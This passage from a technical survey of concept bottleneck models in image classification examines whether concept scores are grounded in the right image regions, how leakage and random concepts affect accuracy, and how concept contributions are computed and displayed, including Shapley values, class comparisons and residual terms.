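| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | separate features | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
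| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | separate features | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | shared features | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

The receptive field has the largest effect. When each feature is limited to a 33-pixel patch, species can be recovered from the scores with 43% accuracy, down from 72% and close to the 37% achievable from the per-photograph labels. Joint training raises species accuracy to 55% but lowers concept accuracy by about 20 points. Shared features lower both accuracies in this design, because concepts in the same patch, such as the colour and pattern of a wing, compete for a single direction.

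Some of the 29 points lost with smaller patches came from legitimate evidence. A small patch can miss the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans the back, and concept accuracy falls too. Changing the backbone may also change more than the receptive field. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence of where species information enters, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy.

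### Heads in place of wings

With small patches, Saralajew and colleagues could trace each score to the exact patch that produced it. They checked whether this patch was near the part of the bird named in the concept, at a distance of no more than 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird. In a model trained on species-wide labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head, which is very distinctive and so provides a convenient shortcut to the species-wide labels.

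Per-photograph labels reduced this shortcut. The model trained with them correctly located 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Both models had the same architecture, so the improvement came from the labels. A small receptive field limits how far evidence can spread, but the score can still depend on the wrong patch.

The researchers also blurred the part that each concept names and measured how much the score fell. The average drop was 0.437 in the model with 33-pixel patches and 0.034 in the CEM. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the scores run from −1 to 1 in one model and from 0 to 1 in the other, and the backbones and test photographs also differ. It is more useful to compare each drop with the effect of blurring other regions in the same model. In the patch-based model, blurring the named part lowered the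 score by 0.355 more than blurring a random region did. In the CEM the difference was only 0.017, and blurring an unrelated part lowered the score almost as much as blurring the named one.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept scores barely changed.

The patch-based model's average also hides its reliance on the head as a shortcut. Blurring the head lowered the model's scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered them by only 0.135.

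### Other tests of location

Earlier tests had found similar problems in other models, including those in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew a heat map for each concept, placed a 90-by-90-pixel box around its brightest point and checked whether the box contained the part of the bird that the concept names. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of hits, averaged over photographs and then over concepts. Koh and colleagues' design scored between 11.7 and 26.2 across eight backbones, and the label-free CBM scored between 12.0 and 32.3. In one photograph, the heat map for "grey forehead" was brightest on the bird's underside. Removing the head lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

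Huang and colleagues blamed averaging features over the whole image. Their model compares each position with 2,000 learned examples of bird parts, keeps the best match for each example and computes the concepts from those matches. With additional training to keep the features aligned with the image, it scored between 42.4 and 70.5 without location labels.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) measured how concept scores respond to changes in the image. One experiment used artificial images in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so that the shape at one position gave no clue about the shape at another. The models identified every shape correctly, but carefully chosen changes to pixels outside a shape's position could move its concept score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than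 0.9 in the deepest networks. Such changes produce images unlike any in training, so the result shows that the models are fragile but doesn't show that they use the wrong evidence on ordinary images.

Their masking test on the bird photographs is more realistic. They blacked out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and recorded the average change in the concept's score:

| Model | Right part masked | Unrelated part masked |
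|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A grounded score should change a lot in the first column and very little in the second, but here the columns are nearly equal. For instance, the tail-colour score can stay the same when the tail is removed, because the model predicts the colour from the head or body. Jeon and colleagues (2025), as reported by Saralajew and colleagues, found that scores in label-free CBMs keep 87–90% of their value when the concept's region is removed.

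Correlated concepts make such shortcuts easy to learn. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well a predictor can do without looking at the concept at all. Suppose that $s$ clues from other concepts each occur in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and that each gives the right value for the hidden concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Some predictor that uses only those clues then has an error of at most

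$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues that each appear in half the images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.08$. Such a predictor would get at least about 92% of the labels right without using the part in question. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores more consistent between images with the same concept label. Species-wide labels on CUB allow at most 200 combinations, one per species.

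### Random concepts that still classify

Good class predictions don't show that a CBM's concepts are right. Users may still take them as a sign of this when the CBM is built on an existing network, because such models usually lack concept labels for the images they classify. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned concept directions with random ones, which have no meaning, and trained only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, a counterpart of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions. Models with real concept lists did only slightly better than random models of the same size.

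The final layer can succeed by recovering the backbone's features from the random scores. Suppose that the features always have the form $(a_1, a_2, 0)$, and that two random units compute

$$s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad s_2 = a_1 - a_2 .$$

Then $a_1 = (s_1+s_2)/3$ and $a_2 = (s_1-2s_2)/3$, so the scores contain all the information in the features. If the original network computed a logit of $3a_1 + 6a_2$, a new final layer can reproduce it exactly as $3s_1 - 3s_2$. If the two units were named "red head" and "striped back", the weights of 3 and −3 would still give the correct logit, but the explanation would be meaningless.

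Schmalwasser and colleagues' general version needs three assumptions. The features must lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a list $z$ of $m$ numbers. The original classifier must be linear, with weights $W$. And the scores must be $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with at least $m$ rows and $\sigma$ is a function that can be undone. The final layer can then compute the original logits as

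$$W\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that recovers $z$ from $PUz$. Real features don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. If they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, a related theorem says that enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between them, and a sufficiently flexible final classifier can still use them. The number of projections needed depends mainly on the surface and can be much smaller than the number of features.

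### Shifted images and systematic mistakes

Accuracy is a poor guide, so Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept layer directly. They call it faithful if its scores match the true concept labels as closely as possible on the images the model will classify. Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than grounding, since a reliable shortcut could satisfy it. They identify two reasons a concept layer may be unfaithful.

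The images that define a concept may differ from the images in the task. A "striped" direction learned from abstract patterns may not work on striped animals. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from earlier theory, which in simplified form is

$$\text{error on the task} \;\le\; \text{error on the concept images} + \tfrac12 \hat d + \text{other terms}.$$

$\hat d$ estimates how different the two sets of images are. It equals $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the sets apart by their features. The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess ($\epsilon = 0.5$) and 2 when it makes no mistakes. In the reported experiments, it correlated above 0.9 with the concept layer's actual errors. Designers can compute it in advance because it requires no concept labels for the task.

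Mistakes in automatic labels are the other cause, though they do little harm if they are unrelated to the features. For example, one feature might be 1 in photographs with water and 0 elsewhere. If a labeller wrongly adds "boat" to one water photograph and wrongly omits it from another, its errors are +1 and −1, which cancel when multiplied by the feature and summed. If it wrongly adds "boat" to both, the sum is 2, and training pulls the "boat" unit towards water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the backbone's features.

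One test of whether concept scores follow the evidence their names suggest used artificial images of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. The correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 classes is known, so it can be applied directly to the scores. If each score tracks the concept it is named after, this fixed rule should work as well as a trained final layer.

| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
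|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, an image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained final layer is nearly perfect, whatever the scores mean. Random mistakes in a quarter of the labels have little effect, as the theory predicts, but systematic mistakes matter. Grounding DINO's row shows a high concept accuracy but a result barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed concepts that were present. As with the bird attributes, a unit that rarely fires can have a high concept accuracy but be useless to the rule.

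The proposed error correlation is less convincing as a way to choose a labeller. It was lowest, and so best, for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), the reverse of their order under the correct rule. The differences are small and the models behind them aren't identical, but designers shouldn't rely on the correlation without also checking how many concepts the labeller misses.

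### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because most concept lists are incomplete and a model without leakage therefore loses accuracy. For example, such a model could not distinguish two sparrow species that share all their listed attributes.

On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the input, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ the part of the model's representation that doesn't stand for named concepts. Sufficiency means that

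$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

or in words, that $R$ holds all the information about the class that the input contains and the concepts lack. Localisation means that what a named concept contributes stays in that concept's own component, and doesn't spread into $R$. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong classes when the true concept labels replace the model's own scores.

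The test used only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.3%, and its named units predicted their concepts about as well as the CBM's did. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two independently trained CBMs with different random starts (4.45). Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01.

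This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts in much the same way as the stricter one. But the largest weights don't show how much of a prediction comes from 500 smaller ones. The extra 26 points of accuracy must come largely through the unnamed units, which an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage could explain no more while being far less accurate. That understates one advantage of the stricter model, whose scores account for its entire prediction, including any mistakes. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, also proves that the two conditions don't guarantee better predictions after a user corrects a concept.

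Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary on CUB, but they want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Defending leakage as necessary also doesn't settle whether the named units are well grounded, and agreement with species-wide labels can't show that they are.

### Training on the right region

Poor grounding has a more direct remedy, which is to tell the model during training where each concept is. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this with the evidence-aligned CBM (EA-CBM). As in Benou and Riklin Raviv's 2025 model, each concept score comes from a map that is part of the prediction. The new element is three training objectives that use outlines or locations of the concepts:

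- The features inside the marked region should match that concept's direction better than any other concept's.
- The concept's map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Disrupting the region should lower the score more than disrupting a similar-sized region elsewhere on the same object.

The last objective is included because a bright spot in the right place doesn't prove that the score depends on that region. After training, the model takes only the image as input.

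Yan and colleagues compared the EA-CBM with twelve other concept models on six datasets, using the same CLIP backbone for every model. They used a looser version of Huang and colleagues' location test, in which the box only has to overlap the right region.

| Dataset | Location score, EA-CBM | Location score, best other | Class accuracy, EA-CBM | Class accuracy, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
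| CUB (birds) | 98.4 | 56.2 | 86.0% | 85.6% |
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 83.2 | 56.0 | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 89.7 | 59.5 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 91.0 | 64.5 | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 99.4 | 88.2 | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | 99.9 | 91.3 | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The improvement comes from the region objectives, not the architecture. Without them, the same model scores 17.8 on CUB. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, the EA-CBM still beats every other model's location score on all six datasets, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its class accuracy stays within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

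Location scores depend heavily on the test's details. Huang and colleagues' model, which scored at least 42.4 on CUB in their own experiments, gets 27.6 in this test despite the looser rule. The EA-CBM also has an obvious advantage in a location test because it was trained on locations. The removal test is therefore more informative, particularly since Yan and colleagues removed regions differently than in training. Removing the right region lowered the EA-CBM's concept scores by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 for a version trained without the disruption objective. Removing other regions lowered them by at most 0.21 in either version. On the dataset with the 0.20 drop, the EA-CBM's response to losing the right region is still weak.

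Finding the right part is also easier than recognising the property. The location test uses only images in which the concept is present, so a "red forehead" unit could pass by responding to foreheads of any colour. Yan and colleagues measured how well each unit ranks images with its concept above images without it. On CUB the EA-CBM scored only 32.1 out of 100, though this was the best of the models they compared. The region objectives didn't help in a single-run comparison, where the score was 32.0 with them and 32.8 without them.

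## Concept contributions when the final layer is linear

A linear final layer computes the logit of class $k$ by adding the contributions $w_{kj}s_j$ and the constant $b_k$, so these terms account for the logit exactly. Oikarinen and colleagues contrast this with pixel-level methods that approximate a network around one input and so aren't always accurate. Setting one score to zero subtracts exactly that concept's contribution from the logit, whatever the other scores are.

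The constant $b_k$ is not part of any concept's contribution. With standardised scores, it is the logit of a photograph that is average on every concept. If a chart of contributions leaves out $b_k$, the values shown won't add up to the logit unless $b_k$ is zero, as in the earlier two-species example.

### Negative scores and the "NOT" label

A standardised score is negative when the photograph scores below the training average, and a weight is negative when the concept counts against the class. That gives four cases:

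| Score | Weight | Effect on the logit | Example for a red-headed woodpecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| above average | positive | raises it | the head is red |
| below average | negative | raises it | the breast isn't rosy |
| above average | negative | lowers it | the breast looks rosy |
| below average | positive | lowers it | the head is hidden |

The bar labeled "NOT a rosy breast" in the label-free CBM's woodpecker chart is an example of the second row. A low score for a rosy breast is evidence for the woodpecker because a rosy breast would be evidence for some other bird.

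"NOT" has two meanings in this literature. In a chart for one photograph, it marks a negative score. In their diagrams of a whole class, Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues use it to mark a negative weight. The two uses give the same label for the rosy breast but different labels for the hidden head, which would appear as "NOT a red head" in the photograph's chart and "a red head" in the class diagram.

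The label also means only that the concept's score is below average, although it suggests that the concept is absent. Suppose almost every training bird has visible feathers, and the unit's raw outputs for "feathers" average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. For a photograph with an output of 2, the unit's estimated probability of feathers is 88%, but the standardised score is −2, so the chart reads "NOT feathers". The reverse happens with rare concepts. If the average output is −4 and the standard deviation is 2, an output of −1 means a probability of only 27%, but the standardised score is +1.5.

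The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores both the photograph and the class name on the same concepts, multiplies each pair of scores, and adds up the products. The class name's scores serve as the weights. Two negative scores would give a positive product, so a concept irrelevant to both the photograph and the class could look like evidence of a match. The model avoids this problem by setting negative scores to zero, but then the absence of a rosy breast can no longer count as evidence for a woodpecker.

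### The choice of baseline

A contribution measures a difference from some reference point, and the reference point is a choice. Suppose a unit's raw output is a similarity of 0.27 for one photograph. Over the training data, the similarities average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the raw weight for species A is 80. Measured from zero, the concept contributes

$$80 \times 0.27 = 21.6 .$$

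Measured from the mean, it contributes

$$80 \times (0.27 - 0.25) = 1.6 ,$$

and the other 20 moves into the constant. The logit is the same either way. In general, for a raw score $p$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a raw weight $\tilde w$,

$$\tilde w\, p = \underbrace{\tilde w\, \mu}_{\text{joins the constant}} + \underbrace{(\tilde w\, \sigma)}_{\text{new weight}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}}_{\text{standardised score}} .$$

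Here the new weight is 0.8 and the standardised score is 2.0, as in the "red head" row of the two-species table. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight and the score but not their product, so only subtracting the mean affects the contribution.

Measuring from zero would make a poor explanation here. A photograph two standard deviations below average, with a similarity of 0.23, would still show a contribution of 18.4. Every photograph's chart would have a large bar for "red head", and the differences between photographs would be hard to see.

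The zero point can also be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model with gender among its inputs. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender contributes 0 to his prediction. If male is coded as 1, it contributes −10, although the two models make identical predictions. Measuring from the mean gives the same contribution under both codings.

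The mean has drawbacks too. For a yes-or-no concept, it can be a value that no real example has, such as 0.3 when 30% of training birds have striped wings. It also depends on which photographs are averaged. Suppose the average similarity for "red head" among woodpeckers alone is 0.265. Against that average, the same photograph's contribution falls from 1.6 to 0.4, because a red head is less unusual among woodpeckers. Both numbers are correct, but they are based on different comparison groups, so a chart should identify the group used. In practice it is nearly always the whole training set. Yan and colleagues, for instance, keep the training means fixed when the model is in use, so that the explanation of one new photograph doesn't depend on the others.

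### Shapley values

Measuring from the mean has a further justification in the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the concepts and the payoff is the logit. Let $v(S)$ be the expected logit when only the scores of the concepts in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of concept $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}\big) - v\big(P_j(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

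where $\pi$ runs through every order in which the $m$ concepts could become known, and $P_j(\pi)$ is the set of concepts that come before $j$ in that order. In words, it is the average change in the expected logit when $j$ becomes known.

This rule is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) list in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*. The shares add up to the whole payoff. Players with identical effects get identical shares. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

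For most models the calculation is slow, because the number of subsets doubles with every added concept. A linear final layer makes it trivial. If the unknown scores are simply replaced by their means,

$$v(S) = b_k + \sum_{j \in S} w_{kj}s_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_{kj}\mu_j ,$$

and learning the score of concept $j$ changes this by $w_{kj}(s_j - \mu_j)$ regardless of what is already known. Every term in the average is the same, so

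$$\phi_j = w_{kj}(s_j - \mu_j).$$

Standardised scores have a mean of zero, so the formula reduces to $w_{kj}s_j$, the ordinary contribution. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula for independent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also holds for correlated features if the calculation ignores the correlation and keeps the unknown scores at their overall means.

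### Correlated concepts

Concepts are often correlated, and there is a case for taking this into account. Someone who learns that a bird has a red crest should expect a red head too, so the unknown "red head" score should no longer sit at its mean. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, work out the result for a linear model with two features. For standardised scores with correlation $\rho$ and a linear relationship between them, it becomes

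$$\phi_1 = w_1 s_1 - \tfrac12 w_1\rho\, s_2 + \tfrac12 w_2\rho\, s_1 ,$$

with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$.

Suppose "red head" has a weight of 0.8 and "red crest" a weight of 0, both score 2.0, and their correlation is 0.8. If the head becomes known first, the expected logit rises from 0 to 1.6, and the crest then adds nothing. If the crest becomes known first, the expected "red head" score rises to 1.6 and the expected logit to 1.28. The head then adds the remaining 0.32. Averaging the two orders gives:

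| Concept | Weight | Ordinary contribution | Shapley value with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| red crest | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The crest gets 40% of the credit even though the final layer multiplies its score by zero. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index isn't an input, but it gets substantial credit when the calculation accounts for its correlation with the inputs.

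They argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data. In one test, they ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their means one at a time. Ranking by the version that ignores correlation lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in their model changes the log odds by exactly $w(s-\mu)$. Their other test is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict it, and ranked the genes by both versions. The version that allows for correlation recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group.

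The ordinary contribution is the better choice for explaining how a CBM reached its prediction, since it gives credit only to scores that the final layer used. But the gene example shows the risk of reading it as biology. If "red head" gets 1.6 and "red crest" gets nothing, the crest may be just as characteristic of the species, and training may have happened to settle on the head.

### Why this class and not another

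Even a complete list of contributions to the winning logit doesn't explain why that class won. The model compares logits, so a concept matters to the choice only if it helps one class more than the other:

$$\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B = (b_A - b_B) + \sum_j (w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})\,s_j .$$

In the two-species example, the constants are zero and the differences are:

| Concept | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
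|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| striped back | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| yellow bill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The missing striped back matters most. It supplies more than half of A's lead, although it makes up only 15% of A's logit. Most of what the red head adds to A it also adds to B, and that part cancels. (For the same reason, adding one number to a concept's weight for every class changes the contributions without changing any prediction.)

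The probabilities also depend on the differences. With two classes, the probability of A is $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 67%. Setting the "red head" score to average lowers it to 62%, while doing the same for "striped back" lowers it to 57%.

Subtracting one list of contributions from another is also correct for Shapley values. Biccari and colleagues prove that for a model with several outputs, any rule that meets the four conditions must explain each output separately. Because the rule is linear, the Shapley values of the difference between two logits are the differences between their Shapley values, so comparing logits requires no separate method.

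The concepts that account for A's lead depend on which species it is compared with. Suppose a third species C has weights of 0.1 for "red head", −0.6 for "striped back" and 1.0 for "yellow bill". Its logit is 0.6, and A leads it by 1.4. All of that lead comes from the red head, because the back and the bill contribute equally to A and C. With 200 species, there are 199 such comparisons for every photograph. The comparison with the runner-up is usually the most useful one to show, since its logit is closest to that of the predicted class.

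Shi and colleagues describe a mistake that only a comparison of two classes can explain. Their model labelled a picture of a barber chair "barbershop", partly because of the concept "a customer". The picture's score for that concept was the same in the calculations for both classes. The difference came from the class names, because the language model that supplied the training targets had rated "a customer" as closer to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31). A chart for "barbershop" alone would reasonably show "a customer" as supporting evidence, but not that the same evidence should have supported the correct class.

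### What a short list leaves out

Most charts show only a few concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues show those with the largest absolute contributions, but their models have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so a list of five leaves out 20 to 30 concepts. The omitted contributions can matter in total even if each is small. If the top five concepts contribute 0.4 each and another 25 contribute −0.06 each, the chart shows a total of 2.0 in favour of the class, while the logit is 0.5.

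Comparing classes makes this worse, because a concept affects the difference if either class uses it. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, nearly every concept in a label-free CBM contributes. Schrodi and colleagues reduce the number with a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts remain per photograph. The model's accuracy is 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for a label-free CBM on the same backbone. The gate removes a smaller share of concepts on birds, where 81 of 200 remain.

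De Santis and colleagues measure how long a list of contributions needs to be by counting how many of the largest absolute contributions to a class are needed to reach 95% of their total. They average this count over photographs and classes to get the number of contributing concepts (NCC). In the two-species example, A's absolute contributions total 2.0. The red head accounts for 80% of that total and the striped back brings the share to 95%, so the count is two.

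Models differ greatly in accuracy when restricted to short lists of concepts. When De Santis and colleagues adjusted the sparsity of each final layer to give an NCC of 5, their M-CBM classified 73.7% of the birds correctly, while the label-free CBM classified 58.1% correctly. On ImageNet the figures were 72.2% and 62.2%. Much of the label-free CBM's usual accuracy therefore depends on contributions that a five-bar chart wouldn't show.

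When large contributions cancel, an explanation can cover most of the absolute contributions and still omit a large share of the logit. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, −4 and 0.4 to a logit, and the explanation includes only the first two. These cover 96% of the absolute total, but they add up to 1.0 and the logit is 1.4, so the omitted concept supplies more than a quarter of it.

Some displays, such as the one *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare models, keep the top five contributions and rescale them to sum to one. Contributions of 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, but so do contributions of 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01. The reader can't tell strong evidence from weak, or see how much the omitted concepts would have added or taken away. An easy improvement is to keep the original units and add two bars, one for the constant and one for the sum of all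 other concepts, so that the chart adds up to the logit again.

### Keeping or removing the top concepts

Researchers can also test a short list of concepts by changing the final layer's inputs. A sufficiency test keeps only the listed concepts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A comprehensiveness test removes them and checks whether the prediction changes.

The two tests can disagree. In the two-species example, keeping only "red head" leaves A ahead by 1.6 to 1.4, so a list containing only that concept is sufficient. Removing the concept lowers A's logit by 1.6, which is 80% of its total, but also lowers B's by 1.4. A therefore stays ahead by 0.4 to −0.1, and the list fails the comprehensiveness test.

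The result also depends on what "removing" a concept means. Setting a standardised score to zero makes the photograph average for that concept. Setting the raw similarity to zero would subtract 21.6 from species A and produce a score that no photograph has.

Shi and colleagues ran both tests on the full ImageNet validation set and the CUB test set. As a control, they kept or removed the same number of concepts chosen at random from those with a positive contribution. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the model then classified correctly:

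| Dataset (normal accuracy) | Concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (81.7) | 1 | 47.4 | 18.3 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| | 2 | 70.7 | 36.2 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| | 3 | 79.2 | 54.9 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| | 5 | 81.7 | 76.4 | 3.9 | 22.1 |
| CUB (76.5) | 1 | 40.4 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 58.8 |
| | 2 | 62.3 | 38.9 | 20.9 | 41.2 |
| | 3 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 7.6 | 27.2 |
| | 5 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

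Three concepts are enough to preserve most of the accuracy on both datasets, and removing them eliminates most of it. The top concepts outperform the random ones in every row.

The perfect-looking result for keeping five concepts means little, however, because the model's normal scoring already counts only the five largest products for each class, so keeping those five barely changes the winning class's score. Keeping five random concepts also works almost as well, particularly on CUB. Shi and colleagues explain that a typical prediction has only about ten concepts to draw from, so a random five will often include several of the top ones. The rows for one to three concepts are better evidence, as is the ImageNet result for removing five, where accuracy is 3.9% after removing the top concepts and 22.1% after removing random ones.

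With an ordinary linear final layer, these tests measure how concentrated the evidence is. They can't show whether the contributions are correct, because removing a concept always lowers the logit by exactly its contribution. If ten concepts contributed equally to every prediction, the top three would do no better than a random three, even though the full list of contributions would be just as faithful. The gap in the table supports using short lists for this model.

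### Where the sum stops

The sum is exact from the concept scores onward, but it doesn't show how those scores arose. If the concept units are linear, each contribution can also be divided among the cells of the concept map. The earlier map for an invented "red head" unit had values of 5 at the head, 4 at the trunk, and 0 and −1 in the background, averaging 2. If 2 is also the standardised score, multiplying each cell by the weight of 0.8 and dividing by four splits the contribution of 1.6 into 1.0 from the head, 0.8 from the trunk, and 0 and −0.2 from the background. Half of the "red head" contribution in the chart therefore comes from the trunk cell.

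The simple arithmetic goes no further back than this, because the features behind each cell are unnamed and come from many nonlinear layers. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the network before the concept layer as "mostly a black box", and De Santis and colleagues say much the same of their own model.

Errors in the scores therefore carry over into the contributions. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, the model predicted "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture contained no such sign. M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". In both cases the contributions identified the concept behind the mistake, which helps someone trying to fix the model, but they couldn't show why the model detected a concept that wasn't there.

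A correct score with the wrong basis is harder to catch than a wrong score, which a person can spot by looking at the picture. The chart of contributions looks the same whether the basis is right or wrong. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model correctly detected the inner side of a lampshade, but its heat map peaked on the lamp's stem.

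## Concept contributions in other models

Weight times score gives an exact breakdown of a logit when the final layer is linear and its only inputs are one score per concept. Many concept-based models drop one of these conditions to gain accuracy, and ordinary networks have no concept scores. Researchers compute contributions for these models in other ways, but the numbers mean different things and often match the model less closely.

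### A residual beside the concepts

The smallest change adds one term. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a linear final layer on the concept scores and freeze it. They then train a second linear layer, the residual, which reads the backbone's features $a$ directly. The logit becomes

$$\text{logit}_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}s_j + r_k \cdot a ,$$

where $r_k$ holds the residual's weights for class $k$. An explanation of one prediction then consists of the usual contributions plus the number $r_k \cdot a$, which has no name.

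The residual's effect on accuracy depends on the concept list. On CIFAR-100, with 170 concepts, adding the residual raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. On the bird photographs, it adds only about two points, from 58.8% to 61.0%.

Suppose the earlier two-species model gains a residual of 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B:

| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
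|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| striped back | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| yellow bill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| residual | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 3.3 | −0.8 |

The model now predicts B, although all three concepts favour A. A chart of B's concept contributions would show a large bar for "red head" and give no hint of this. The chart needs a bar for the residual, ideally with the residual's training average moved into the constant. A single figure for the unexplained share of the choice is

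$$\frac{|\Delta r|}{|\Delta r| + \sum_j |\Delta c_j|},$$

where $\Delta r$ and $\Delta c_j$ are the differences in the last column. Here it is $1.5/2.2$, or 68%. Over a whole test set, it also helps to report how many predictions change when the residual is dropped. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual stepped in only when the concepts gave the wrong answer, but they warn that it may dominate if the concepts are insufficient.

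The division between concepts and residual is partly a product of the training order. Each score is itself a weighted sum of features, $s_j = v_j \cdot a$, so for any number $\delta$,

$$w_{kj}s_j + r_k\cdot a = (w_{kj}-\delta)\,s_j + (r_k + \delta v_j)\cdot a .$$

The whole contribution of "red head" could move into the residual without changing any prediction. Training the concept weights first prevents this, because the residual is then fitted only to what they miss. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant that feeds concept scores and features side by side into one final layer, so nothing in training favors the named concepts.

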